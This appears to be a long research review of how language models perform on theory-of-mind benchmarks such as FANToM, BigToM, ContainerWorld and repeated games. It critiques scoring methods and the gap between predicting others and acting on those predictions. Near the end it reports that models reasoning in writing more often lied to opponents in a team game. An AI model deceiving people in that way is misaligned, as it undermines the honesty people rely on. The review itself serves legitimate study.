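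Some models scored higher when they wrote out their reasoning, but not all did. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, tested a range of models on 64 of the conversations. GPT-4o scored 11.1% on "All" when it answered directly and 40.7% with a chain-of-thought prompt. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 37.9%, but o3-mini, also a reasoning model, scored no higher than 1.9% at any setting. With so few conversations, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but o3-mini's shortfall is far too large for that.

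The same paper introduced a method called thought-tracing. A model goes through the conversation step by step, writes down several guesses about what a character is thinking, and gives more weight to the guesses that best explain what the character says or does next. It then uses these notes to answer the questions. Combined with a chain-of-thought prompt, the method raised GPT-4o to 54.7%. When the researchers removed the stage in which the model infers what the character perceived, GPT-4o's score with thought-tracing alone fell by 17 points. Removing the weights instead did not lower it. On FANToM, at least, the useful step seems to have been working out who had heard what.

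De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, compared these scores with results on three other tests and found that reasoning models had their largest advantage on FANToM. They attribute this to the "All" score, which falls when a model answers inconsistently. They think reasoning training makes models more reliable at something they could already do, rather than giving them a new ability. This fits GPT-4o's large gain from a change of prompt alone. It doesn't explain why the smaller reasoning models, including o3-mini, did so badly, and de Haan and colleagues concede that they have no satisfactory explanation.

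Lukas Frei reran part of FANToM in 2026 on four of that year's frontier models. GPT-5.5 came first with 67.4% on "All", and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. Frei compares these results with a previous best of 12.3%, which GPT-4 scored without a chain of thought. GPT-4 reached 26.6% with a chain of thought, which is a fairer comparison for models that reason before they answer.

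As in 2023, models came closer to human performance when choosing between two stated beliefs than when listing everyone who knew something. In one conversation, Josue described how volunteering in a village in Ecuador had changed his priorities, and Nathaniel joined only afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel had heard the story. GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake in another conversation, where it didn't count a character called Cash as knowing something he could have gathered from a remark he heard, because nobody had stated it explicitly. Frei found that this excessive caution was fairly persistent and led models to leave people off their lists. Chain-of-thought prompts had already pushed errors in that direction in 2023.

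Single belief questions are close to solved under good conditions. Using RecToM, a prompting method from *Mind the Perspective* (2026), the best model answered 97.5% of 324 FANToM belief questions correctly, though that figure excludes questions that ask for lists. *OmniToM* (2026), a different test, also suggests that keeping track of each person's information is the hard part. It asks models to label the beliefs in a story. GPT-5 was right about the order of a belief (whose belief about whose) 95.2% of the time but scored 66.9% on who had access to the information, its lowest score for any kind of label.

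### How much of the improvement is real?

Frei ran 174 of the benchmark's 870 sets, which gives GPT-5.5's score a margin of error of about seven points either way. The sample's composition matters more, because it keeps FANToM's mix of sets in which somebody missed the information and control sets in which nobody did, whereas the main scores from 2023 cover only the first, harder kind. If the 67.4% pools both kinds, it overstates GPT-5.5's performance relative to those scores. For example, if a quarter of the sets were controls and the model got all of those right, its score on the rest would be about 57%.

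Frei also replaced the original grading program, which searched a model's answers for certain words and names, with a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano. A program that only looks for names would mark "Linda, David and Sally, but not Kailey" as wrong because Kailey's name appears. Some of the very low list scores from 2024, including Claude 3 Opus's, may be partly due to wordy answers like this. In their 2025 paper, Kim and colleagues had to give reasoning models extra instructions about how to format their answers, and found that scores were significantly lower without them.

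Free responses were even harder to mark. The original program compared numerical representations of sentences to check whether an answer was closer in meaning to the right belief or the wrong one. By that measure Falcon 40B, a weak model, scored 72.1% with a chain-of-thought prompt and beat GPT-4, although its answers shared few words with the correct ones. Kim and colleagues knew that nonsense could pass this check, so they also reported word overlap. A language model is probably a better judge, but it also makes mistakes, and changing the grader means that some of the rise in scores since 2023 may come from fairer marking.

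The human baseline is the weakest part of the comparison. Eleven computer science students answered the 32 sets, with one student per set. With so few sets, the true human score could plausibly be from 72% to 95%. People are probably still ahead of GPT-5.5, but the lead could be under ten points or over thirty.

The students also had an easier task, with only a few chances to get a set wrong compared with about a dozen for a model. They answered the multiple-choice belief question and the two lists, but not the yes/no questions, which Kim and colleagues considered redundant for anyone who had already written the lists. Omitting them is reasonable for a person, who would presumably just look back at the list, but it assumes that people are consistent across formats, which is part of what the score is supposed to measure.

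Some of the official answers are also open to dispute. In one conversation, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves, and later Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The test question is what Collin thinks Nina knows about the tradition. FANToM's official answer is that he thinks she is unaware of it, because Nina wasn't there when he explained it. The model answered that he thinks she knows, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. Most readers would probably find the model's answer at least as good.

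The templates are a likely source of this confusion. InstructGPT was given templates saying that a character who joins "comes back after leaving the conversation", and the short version of each conversation omits the earlier parts. A character can therefore announce a return without having appeared before, as a man named Alec does in one of the original paper's examples, a discussion of retirement savings.

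Human annotators did check the multiple-choice belief answers, and Kim and colleagues removed the roughly 8.6% of question sets that the annotators marked as wrong. The lists depend on who was present. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024) adds labels to FANToM's short conversations for what each character perceives, and explicitly states the assumption that a character perceives everything said between joining and leaving. This makes the answers easy to derive, but it doesn't account for mistaken identity or a character who wasn't listening.

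Nobody has established how many sets have disputable answers. If many do, neither people nor models could score 100%, and some of the best models' remaining errors would be errors in the test. When a reader raised a similar point with Frei, he agreed that some failures may come from a different but equally valid reading of who is who, and suggested that such tests should examine a model's reasoning as well as its answer.

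A high "All" score means that a model's answers agree with each other and with the official ones, but a model could achieve this by following a simple rule. Characters in FANToM announce when they leave and return, so a model that always treated whoever said "I'm back" as uninformed would answer correctly about Kailey in every format without considering what she had missed.

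## Can models reason from belief to action and back?

Language models are fairly good at predicting what a person will do from what the person believes and wants. They are worse at working out what someone must have believed from what they did. A model's answers in the two directions can also contradict each other, and some researchers conclude that models have no general grasp of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. That conclusion rests mainly on tests of one model, GPT-4o, and other explanations fit much of the results.

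Inferring beliefs from actions matters in practice because people rarely state their beliefs. If Matt, the athlete in Gu and colleagues' example, orders the contaminated burger, a good assistant would infer that he hasn't heard about the hormone.

### One formula for both directions

Suppose a man is standing next to a closed box, with a covered basket across the room. He likes apples, dislikes oranges and thinks the basket holds apples. Reasoning forward, from belief to action, means predicting where he will go. He will open the box if he thinks it holds apples too, and walk to the basket if he thinks the box holds only oranges. SimpleToM's behaviour questions ask for this kind of prediction.

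The backward direction starts from the action. The man walks past the box to the basket, so what did he think was in the box? Bayes' rule connects this question to the first one:

P(belief | action, desire) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief | desire)

The left side is how probable a belief is once we have seen what he did. The first factor on the right is a forward prediction, the chance that he would do this if he held that belief. The second is how probable the belief was before he acted. The sign ∝ means that we compute the product for every possible belief, then scale the results to add up to 100%.

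With some invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| He thinks the box holds | Probability before he moves | Chance that he would walk to the basket | Product | Probability after he walks to the basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 4.8% |
| Apples and oranges | 1/3 | 0.10 | 0.033 | 9.5% |
| Oranges | 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.300 | 85.7% |

So he probably thought it held oranges. If the box had a label saying "apples", we might start with 80% for apples and 10% for each of the others, and the same walk would raise oranges only to 64%. If he liked both fruits, he would have no reason to cross the room whatever he thought was in the box. The three chances would be about equal, and we would learn almost nothing about his belief from his walk.

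Reasoning backward from action to belief therefore takes more work, because it requires predicting what the man would do under each belief he might have had and then comparing the predictions. It is harder still when we don't know what he likes, because he might also have walked past a box of apples if he disliked apples. The only extra knowledge about people it needs is how common each belief is. Someone can use the same expectations about behaviour in both directions, and their answers should then be consistent.

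### BigToM

Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, introduced BigToM, the first large test to separate the two directions. GPT-4 filled in 200 story templates, and the researchers made 25 versions of each, for a total of 5,000 questions. In one story a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. BigToM asks three main kinds of question about such stories:

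- **Forward belief:** the story says whether Noor saw the swap, and the model has to say which milk she believes is in the pitcher.
- **Forward action:** the story again says whether she saw the swap, but the model has to say what she will do.
- **Backward belief:** the story says what she did but not whether she saw the swap, and the model has to say what she believes.

Another story shows how the backward question works. Mei, a pearl diver, spots a promising oyster. An octopus opens it, revealing that it is empty, and swims away. Mei then dives down to collect the oyster, so she presumably still believes it contains a pearl.

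Each question has two options and comes in a true-belief version, in which the character has found out about the change, and a false-belief version, in which she hasn't. Gandhi and colleagues gave a model credit for a false belief only if it also got the true-belief version right. Otherwise a model that had missed the swap would seem to understand that Noor doesn't know about it. Guessing gets both versions right 25% of the time. The table shows GPT-4's percentage accuracy when it answered without examples.

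| Question | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward belief | 99 | 98 | 97 |
| Forward action | 98 | 81 | 79 |
| Backward belief | 86 | 53 | 40 |

The drop from 98% to 81% on false beliefs is a 17-point gap between explicit and applied theory of mind, about half the gap between awareness and behaviour that GPT-4 later showed on SimpleToM. BigToM's stories state whether Noor saw the swap, so a model has less to infer.

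In a second version of the backward test, the researchers added a sentence stating the character's initial belief, for example that Noor believes the pitcher has oat milk. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 62% on true beliefs and rose from 53% to 77% on false beliefs. The share of stories in which it got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right stayed at 40%. So the extra sentence led GPT-4 to repeat the initial belief more often, but did not make it better at telling from the character's actions whether she still held it. The figures imply that, with or without the sentence, GPT-4 attributed the same belief to the character whatever she did in about 59% of stories.

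People also found backward questions hard. They answered 82% of the true-belief versions and 72% of the false-belief ones correctly, probably because a story that doesn't say whether Noor saw the swap leaves room for doubt. Because people had seen a demonstration first, Gandhi and colleagues consider it fairer to compare them with GPT-4 when it was given one example. GPT-4 then scored 68% and 85%, an average of 76.5% compared with 77% for people, so its disadvantage on backward questions was smaller than the table suggests.

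The other four models did much worse. Most failed to predict actions based on false beliefs, and they generally scored far below chance on backward questions. GPT-4 did well on BigToM by 2023 standards, but the benchmark scored each direction separately against the official answers and didn't test whether a model's forward predictions agreed with its backward inferences.

### Fruit and films

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They argue that theory of mind counts as a theory only if it is a single causal model, meaning one set of principles about how mental states produce behaviour. Such a model should make systematic predictions, apply equally well to unfamiliar situations, and give inferences that match its predictions. It doesn't have to resemble the human one, so a model that predicted people would seek out fruit they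 dislike could pass, as long as it also inferred that a man who walks over to the oranges dislikes oranges.

The man with the box and the basket comes from their first test, ContainerWorld. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, and the basket is about fifty steps away. The researchers tried every combination of what the man believes, what he likes and what the containers really hold, for a total of 243 prompts. For each prompt, they asked GPT-4o which container he would choose and recorded the probability it gave to "box" and to "basket". They ran the tests in November 2024.

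They compared these predictions with a simple human-like rule, under which the man opens the nearby box unless he thinks that only the basket has something he likes. GPT-4o agreed with the rule in 87% of cases, according to a 2025 manuscript of the paper. A model that always answered "box" would have agreed in 85% of cases. However, the percentages in the manuscript imply that GPT-4o chose the basket in 34 of the 36 cases where the rule gives that answer, and in 29 cases where the rule gives "box".

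The second test, MovieWorld, has the same structure as ContainerWorld. A man is at a foreign film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each lasts two hours, so he can see only one. The films are action, romance or both, and the long wait replaces the long walk. Every ContainerWorld prompt has a counterpart here, so a model that applied the same principles to both worlds should give nearly the same probabilities. GPT-4o's agreement with the human-like rule fell to 60%, and its action predictions in the two worlds had a correlation of only .48.

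Muchovej and colleagues also tested the reverse inference in both worlds. They told GPT-4o what the man did and asked for his beliefs, his desires or both together. They then checked in two ways whether its answers fitted its forward predictions.

The first check uses Bayes' rule. The researchers put GPT-4o's own forward predictions into the formula, worked out what it should infer from each action, and compared this with what it did infer. The second, more lenient check counts how often GPT-4o predicts the same action when given the mental state it inferred from that action. For example, if GPT-4o infers from the man's walk to the basket that he thought the box held oranges, it should also predict that a man who thinks so will walk to the basket.

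The table shows the results for the backward questions. The Bayesian figures come from *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and shorter account of the work.

| GPT-4o inferred | Correlation between the two worlds | Bayesian check, films (correlation) | Lenient check, fruit | Lenient check, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
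| Beliefs | .78 | .03 | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Desires | .18 | .57 | 57.6% | 83.5% |
| Both together | .39 | .13 | 55.6% | 88.9% |

In ContainerWorld, none of the three inferences correlated positively with what Bayes' rule required. Only beliefs carried over well from one world to the other. Muchovej and colleagues expected a consistent model to score close to 100% on the lenient check. They conclude that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated.

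"Unrelated" is too strong, because GPT-4o's inferences usually did explain the man's action with the films. Each world had only 18 prompts about beliefs and desires together, so the last row's percentages correspond to 10 correct answers for the fruit and 16 for the films. A model that ignored the man's action and gave the same answer either way would have got exactly 9, and GPT-4o was barely better than that with the fruit.

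### No causal model, or an inconsistent one?

Muchovej and colleagues attribute these results to GPT-4o having learned which actions tend to go with which descriptions of people, without a general causal model linking minds to behaviour. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) calls this "associative" rather than "causal" theory of mind. Associative theory of mind would explain why a model can do well on one test and badly on another that differs only in its details.

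Another possibility is that GPT-4o has a causal model but uses it unreliably, which would add noise and lower the correlation between the two worlds. If the same principles produced the answers in both worlds but accounted for only about half of the variation in each set, the correlation would be about .5, close to the .48 for actions. The researchers read GPT-4o's probabilities directly, so the noise can't come from random sampling of answers, but it could come from sensitivity to small differences in wording. Asking the fruit questions again with different names and fruit would test this. If the two sets of fruit answers agreed almost perfectly, this kind of noise could not explain their low correlation with the film answers.

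Noise doesn't explain the forward predictions about films very well, though, because the errors all go in one direction. The manuscript's percentages imply that GPT-4o had the man wait for the later film in all 36 cases where the human-like rule does, and in another 97 where it doesn't. A causal model that treats waiting as much less of a burden than walking would produce the same pattern. Muchovej and colleagues suspect that the change from effort to time lowered the agreement. If so, GPT-4o may have applied the same principles with a different but reasonable view of how much of a burden an 85-minute delay is at a film festival.

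The two worlds also aren't quite equivalent. Someone who likes apples but not oranges can take just an apple from a mixed box, but someone who likes action but not romance can't watch only the action in an action-romance, so he has a good reason to wait for a pure action film. Under the human-like rule, he goes to the earlier film anyway. Similarly, a man who enjoys both genres might wait for a film that combines them. These two situations make up 36 of the 243 prompts, so they could account for over a third of the 97 disagreements.

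Finally, in the prompts that Muchovej and colleagues printed in the short account, the question about John is which container he *would* take fruit from, but the question about Alex is which screening he *should* go to. As in the Sally-Anne test, "would" and "should" questions can have different answers. Alex's prompt includes what each film really is, and the best advice for him depends on that rather than on what he believes.

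These problems weaken the comparison between worlds, but they don't affect the Bayesian check, which compares GPT-4o with itself in a single world. If GPT-4o puts a low penalty on waiting, its inferences should reflect that too. GPT-4o's failure on this check is the best evidence that it wasn't using one causal model in both directions.

Even so, the result shows only that GPT-4o didn't make the backward inference under the conditions of the test. The researchers had it fill in a short form with no room to reason first, and a backward inference has many extra steps to complete before writing the first word. The form's answer options may also have caused errors. In the sample prompt, GPT-4o could answer only "apples" or "oranges" for each container, although the forward test included people who believed a container held both. If the researchers used these options throughout, GPT-4o could not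 give some of the right answers.

GPT-4o did far better when it could reason in writing. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested the model in both directions in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*. In the forward task, it predicted which of two gambles a person would choose, for nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles. In the backward task, it saw someone's choices from various groups of sweets and judged which of two choices showed a stronger liking for a particular sweet. For example, taking that sweet instead of two others suggests a stronger liking than taking it when nothing else was on offer.

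With a chain of thought, GPT-4o's forward predictions correlated at .94 with a rule that people always choose the gamble with the highest expected value, and its backward judgments correlated at .95 with those implied by assuming that people choose rationally. Without a chain of thought, the correlations were .28 and .59. Liu and colleagues conclude that models apply one consistent view of human decisions in both directions. That view is wrong, since people's real choices correlated at only .48 with expected value. But people make the same mistake about each other, and GPT-4o's backward judgments correlated at .97 with human ones.

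This is the main evidence against the claim that GPT-4o has no causal model, but it doesn't refute the claim. The two tasks had different content, so Liu and colleagues couldn't use Bayes' rule to check whether GPT-4o's backward inferences followed from its forward predictions. They also asked about preferences, not beliefs, and nobody in either task was mistaken about anything. A model could do well on the gambles by multiplying payoffs by probabilities, without representing why people choose as they do. When the items were electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlation between GPT-4o's backward inferences and those of the rational models fell to about .7.

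Still, the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that GPT-4o was inconsistent or noisy when it had to answer immediately, and only Liu and colleagues also let it reason. GPT-4o can probably apply a reasonable account of how people choose when it works through the steps, but its immediate answers don't seem to depend reliably on one. If having a causal model means using it for every answer, GPT-4o doesn't have one, and it isn't clear that people do either. Muchovej and colleagues didn't run their checks on human participants, and according to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers still disagree about how human theory of mind works.

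### Newer models

In the 2025 conference abstract of their paper, Muchovej and colleagues drew a conclusion about GPT-4o alone. In the 2026 text, they extend it to current language models in general, arguing that such models struggle to learn causal structure from statistical patterns. They also acknowledge that they tested only one model and that a later one might differ.

GPT-4o matched the human-like rule well in ContainerWorld but failed the consistency checks there. This is enough to establish their claim that good predictions don't guarantee a consistent understanding of the person, but one model's failure can't show that all models fail. GPT-4o is also an especially risky model to generalize from. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models had to estimate where a character with a false belief would look for an object.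 GPT-5 gave almost 100% to the right place in every condition, while GPT-4o gave it 43% in one condition and about 77% in others.

Nobody appears to have published the ContainerWorld checks for a newer model. The method needs the probabilities behind each answer, and the developers of some models, including Claude 3.5, didn't make these available. Newer results do exist for each direction, and models still do poorly at reasoning from actions back to beliefs when they answer without help.

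In *UserHarness*, Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) report that GPT-5.4 got 86.9% on BigToM when asked directly, though this figure combines both directions. On MMToM-QA, in which a model reads about someone searching a home and has to infer the person's beliefs or goals, it got 48.7%, about the same as guessing between two options. GPT-OSS-120B, an older model from the same company, got 64.2%, so GPT-5.4's score may partly reflect how the researchers ran it.

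Performance is much better when a computer program compares the possible goals and beliefs. The same paper lists a score of 83.0% on MMToM-QA for AutoToM, a system that combines GPT-4o with a procedure for working backwards from actions. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes how such systems can work. The program proposes possible goals and beliefs, a language model estimates how likely the observed action would be under each of them, and the program keeps whichever explains the actions best. This wouldn't help if GPT-4o's estimates were worthless, so AutoToM's score suggests that GPT-4o mostly lacks the ability to use them to work backwards from actions to goals and beliefs.

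Qian and colleagues' system scored even higher on the same test, reaching 97.8% with GPT-5.4. But this is weak evidence of GPT-5.4's ability, because a version with only hand-written rules and no language model scored 91.3%, after the researchers had refined the rules on the test's questions.

In real life, reasoning backward from actions usually means learning about someone over time. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* (2026), Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues had several recent models watch people play simple games for many rounds. The best models predicted the players' moves almost as accurately as human observers. However, their predictions didn't improve from round to round, and they couldn't use a player's behavior in one game to predict that player's moves in another. A player's greed or caution is a motive, not a belief, but the failure resembles GPT-4o's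 trouble with desires, which carried over worst between the fruit and the films. The result may depend on the task, since GPT-5 did about as well as people in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), where it played one of these games itself.

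## Do models use others' beliefs when they must act themselves?

Models often don't use others' beliefs when choosing what to do, at least when they have to act immediately. Models have correctly predicted what a partner would do and then chosen their own move as if they hadn't made the prediction. The best recent models do much better in short games if they can reason in writing first, but they still do badly in longer tasks where several agents each know different things.

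The questions so far have mostly been about what somebody else believes or will do. To warn Matt about his burger, his assistant would also have to notice that his mistaken belief gives it a reason to act.

### Choosing whom to help

*How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (Zhou, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) tested this step with stories from ToMi, an older set of Sally-Anne problems. In one, Owen thinks a suit is in the cupboard because he left before Nathan moved it to a basket. ToMi asks where Owen will look for the suit. Zhou and colleagues added that both men plan to use the suit soon, and asked the model which character it would most want to help by telling him where the suit is. The right answer is Owen, because Nathan already knows.

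| Model | Where will he look? (%) | Whom would you help? (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93 | 50 |
| PaLM 2, larger version | 87 | 30 |
| PaLM 2, smaller version | 87 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 74 | 15 |
| Guessing | 50 | 26 |

People found the new question easy. Twenty raters answered it for about 80 of the stories, and at least 17 agreed on each story. GPT-3.5 and the smaller PaLM 2 model scored well below chance, so something was leading them to the wrong character.

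Zhou and colleagues gave the models hints to find out what was missing. In one, they said only that the information was about an item's location. In another, they stated the key prediction, that Owen will look for the suit in the cupboard. Both hints raised scores a lot, but a third, describing the positions of the cupboard and basket, made little difference. The first hint is better evidence than the second, which names Owen, because a model might pick him for that reason alone. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models could make the necessary inference but didn't work out which inference the question required.

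They also prompted the model to predict what problems the characters may run into and then consider which action would help. This raised GPT-4's score from 50% to 71%, whereas an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt did not improve it significantly.

### A partner who takes turns

In Zhou and colleagues' stories, the model makes one choice on behalf of strangers. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 plays with a partner and has its own stake in the outcome. One of the games is the Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple want to go out together but disagree about where. If both choose football, the player who prefers football gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If both choose ballet, the scores are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything.

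People who play this game repeatedly often settle into taking turns. Akata and colleagues therefore programmed a partner that alternated between the two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in all ten rounds, so the players' choices matched in only five. It earned 50 points, but would have earned 85 by following the partner's pattern. Changing the labels, the order of the options, the currency or the cover story made no difference.

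GPT-4 had detected the pattern. When the researchers also asked it to predict its partner's next move, it did so correctly from round 5 onwards. As an outside observer of the same game, it predicted correctly from round 3.

When Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 predict its partner's move before choosing its own in the Battle of the Sexes, it began to alternate from round 5. Stubborn play sometimes gets the other player to give in, but GPT-4 probably wasn't using it as a deliberate tactic, since we wouldn't expect a request for a prediction to make it abandon one. In an experiment with 195 participants, people who played the game against the version that predicted first coordinated more often and scored higher.

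Not all of GPT-4's unfriendly play is a failure of this kind. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that its partner would defect once and cooperate in every other round. GPT-4 defected throughout, which is selfish but earns the most points against such a partner.

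### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) named the two abilities in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict others' behaviour, while functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt to others by responding rationally to their behaviour.

The distinction between literal and functional theory of mind differs from the one between explicit and applied theory of mind. Gu and colleagues count "Will Mary pay for the chips?" as an applied question, but it is literal by Riemer and colleagues' definition because the model only predicts what someone else will do. A model could therefore get full marks on SimpleToM without showing any functional theory of mind.

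In their experiments, Riemer and colleagues measure the literal ability by the share of a partner's moves that the model predicts correctly. They measure the functional ability by regret, the reward that a model misses by not playing the best response to its partner:

functional regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is what the model earned in round t, and r*ₜ is what the best possible player would have earned against the same partner. To compare the two abilities, they also calculate the regret of an imaginary player who always makes the best reply to the model's predictions. If a model used its own predictions, its regret would be about as low as that player's.

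Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If that move is rock, a sensible player soon plays only paper and has a regret close to zero. Someone who ignores the partner and plays all three moves equally often has a regret of 1 per round.

| Player | Partner's moves predicted (%) | Regret per round if it used its predictions | Actual regret per round |
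|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4 | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8 | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1 | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7 | 0.050 | 0.542 |

Llama 2 70B predicted nearly every move but still played almost as badly as random choice. Mixtral, the best of the language models in this first experiment, had over ten times the regret it would have had if it had acted on its predictions. It showed similar gaps in the Battle of the Sexes and the prisoner's dilemma.

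Making a prediction first did not solve the problem here, although it had worked for GPT-4. Mixtral still had a regret of 0.643 with its own predictions in the prompt, even though 92% of them were correct. Riemer and colleagues then told the newer Llama 3 70B the payoffs and the move its partner was about to make. The model's regret in rock, paper, scissors was 0.238, compared with 0.083 for the simple program, which had to learn everything by trial and error.

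That last result suggests that much of the trouble had little to do with theory of mind. A player who knows that the partner will play rock only needs to remember that paper beats rock. Riemer and colleagues point to the difficulty of reasoning over a long record of past rounds.

The high prediction scores also need careful interpretation, because the researchers got them by having the models continue the record of the game, and almost any language model will continue a long run of "rock" with "rock". When they asked Mixtral for a prediction as a question instead, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%. With a chain of thought, its accuracy was 33.5%, no better than guessing, yet its regret in actual play was only 0.648, lower than the 0.998 it would have had by following its predictions. The size of the gap, and even its direction, therefore depended on how the researchers asked.

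A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 showed the same reversal. In rock, paper, scissors, it predicted only 63.7% of its partner's moves, but its regret was 0.074, slightly lower than the simple program's. It was less reliable against tit-for-tat partners, whose moves depend on the model's own. In the prisoner's dilemma, it predicted 88.9% of such a partner's moves, but its regret was 4.789 per round, compared with 0.248 for the program.

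### Are the usual tests broken?

Riemer and colleagues argue from these results that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are "broken". The tests come from psychology, where people's answers about someone else can stand in for observations of their own behaviour. If a person tells us that her opponent always plays rock, we don't need to check that she will play paper. We assume that the reasoning behind her answer also guides her actions. Riemer and colleagues call this self-consistency, and their experiments show that we can't assume it in a language model.

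Riemer and colleagues discuss several objections, the most interesting of which comes from game theory. Playing rock, paper and scissors equally often is the equilibrium strategy because no opponent can exploit it. On this view, a model that ignores its partner's habits is playing correctly. They agree that this may be ideal among perfectly rational AI systems, but models mostly deal with people and other imperfect partners. Against someone who plays rock a hundred times in a row, the equilibrium strategy wins only about a third of the rounds.

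Riemer and colleagues accept that prediction is enough for some uses in which a person makes the decisions, but add that even then people would usually like a recommendation as well. They also agree that further training would easily fix the failures in these small games. However, they argue that companies don't retrain a model for each user, so it has to adapt from the conversation alone. They defend the word "broken" because a high literal score could mislead people into trusting a model to act.

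The main argument seems right, and it doesn't depend on the exact size of the gaps. We can't infer how a model will act from a test of prediction unless good prediction comes with good action, and in these models it didn't. But Riemer and colleagues overstate the contrast with people. Adults in the director task reach for a candle that they know the director can't see, so people aren't fully self-consistent either. Also, a partner who always plays rock has no beliefs worth inferring, so testing whether models act on others' beliefs requires a game in which a player can hold a false belief.

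### Ask, tell or pass

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a team game to test whether models act on what others believe. The model is player A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. It reads a description of people putting objects into containers, moving them around, and entering and leaving a room. Everyone in the room sees what happens there, while anyone outside sees only who comes and goes. The model then learns which player must name the contents of a particular container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point.

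Before the answer, the model can tell someone what is in a container, ask someone, or pass. Telling or asking deducts half a point, while passing has no penalty. Telling B the truth therefore gains a net half point if B wrongly thinks the bag holds an apple, but loses half a point if B is already right.

| Task | When to speak | When to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Self Knowledge | The model must answer, but it left the room while others stayed: ask B | The model was in the room throughout |
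| Teammate Knowledge | B must answer, but B left and missed a change: tell B | B was in the room throughout |
| True vs False Belief | B left and is now wrong: tell B | B left but is still right |
| Teammate vs Opponent | A teammate needs information: ask or tell | An opponent needs it (lying also counts as correct) |

Ackerman used 26 combinations of who knows what, and gave each to the models ten times with different objects and containers. A model that always chose the same one of a task's two plausible actions would score 50%. He tested 28 models released since May 2024, along with ten people from online channels about AI alignment. These people were probably more attentive than average, and Ackerman uses their results only to confirm that the tasks are clear and that people can do them. The ten people did similarly well on all four.

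Many of the models played in two ways, either naming an action immediately or reasoning in writing first.

### With and without written reasoning

Ackerman reports that without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task. The newest models matched people on the tasks about other players' minds. No model did notably better than chance at recognising its own ignorance, and newer models were no better at this than older ones.

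The cut-off is less clear than that summary suggests. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both older than GPT-5, were among the models Ackerman later used for his control experiments, and every model in that group scored at least 76.7% on Teammate Knowledge.

High scores on Teammate Knowledge may not show that a model uses B's beliefs, though. A model could get every question right by telling B the answer whenever B has left the room, without considering what B believes. The same rule would score only 50% on True vs False Belief, where B has always left but sometimes still has a correct belief. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.3% on the first task and 60.0% on the second, close to what the rule would produce. In one trial, it saw C put an orange in the bag before B left, but still gave up half a point to tell B that the bag held an orange. GPT-5.2 scored 98.3% on both tasks, so it must have been using a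 better method than this rule.

Ackerman's load experiments also suggest that the successful models were tracking beliefs. He made some descriptions longer by adding irrelevant events, which had little effect on immediate answers. In others he kept the number of events the same but added changes in what people knew, for instance by having someone move an object so that B's belief became false and then true again. These changes lowered scores, which should not have happened if the models were only checking whether B had left.

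With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on all four tasks, and several reached the human level at recognising their own ignorance. Reasoning helped most by stopping models from sharing information unnecessarily. In the same orange scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that B had been present and already knew, and passed. Reasoning also made models better at deception, as they more often gave up half a point to lie to an opponent who would otherwise have answered correctly. However, the latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than earlier ones.

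### Two controls

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* lists three possible reasons for a gap between literal and functional theory of mind. A model may lack the ability, have it but not use it unless asked, or represent beliefs without connecting them to its choice of action. Ackerman ran two control experiments, both with immediate answers, that help to separate these explanations.

In the first control, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knows or believes, such as "B believes the bag contains an apple", so that models didn't have to infer it. He kept the rules, actions and points the same. A model that fails because it can't turn beliefs into the right action, or because it doesn't understand the game, should still fail. He gave the list to seven models that had done well on at least part of the game.

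| Task | With the story (%) | With the list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Self Knowledge | 53.2 | 91.9 |
| Teammate Knowledge | 89.3 | 98.1 |
| True vs False Belief | 64.3 | 97.4 |
| Teammate vs Opponent | 60.9 | 76.6 |

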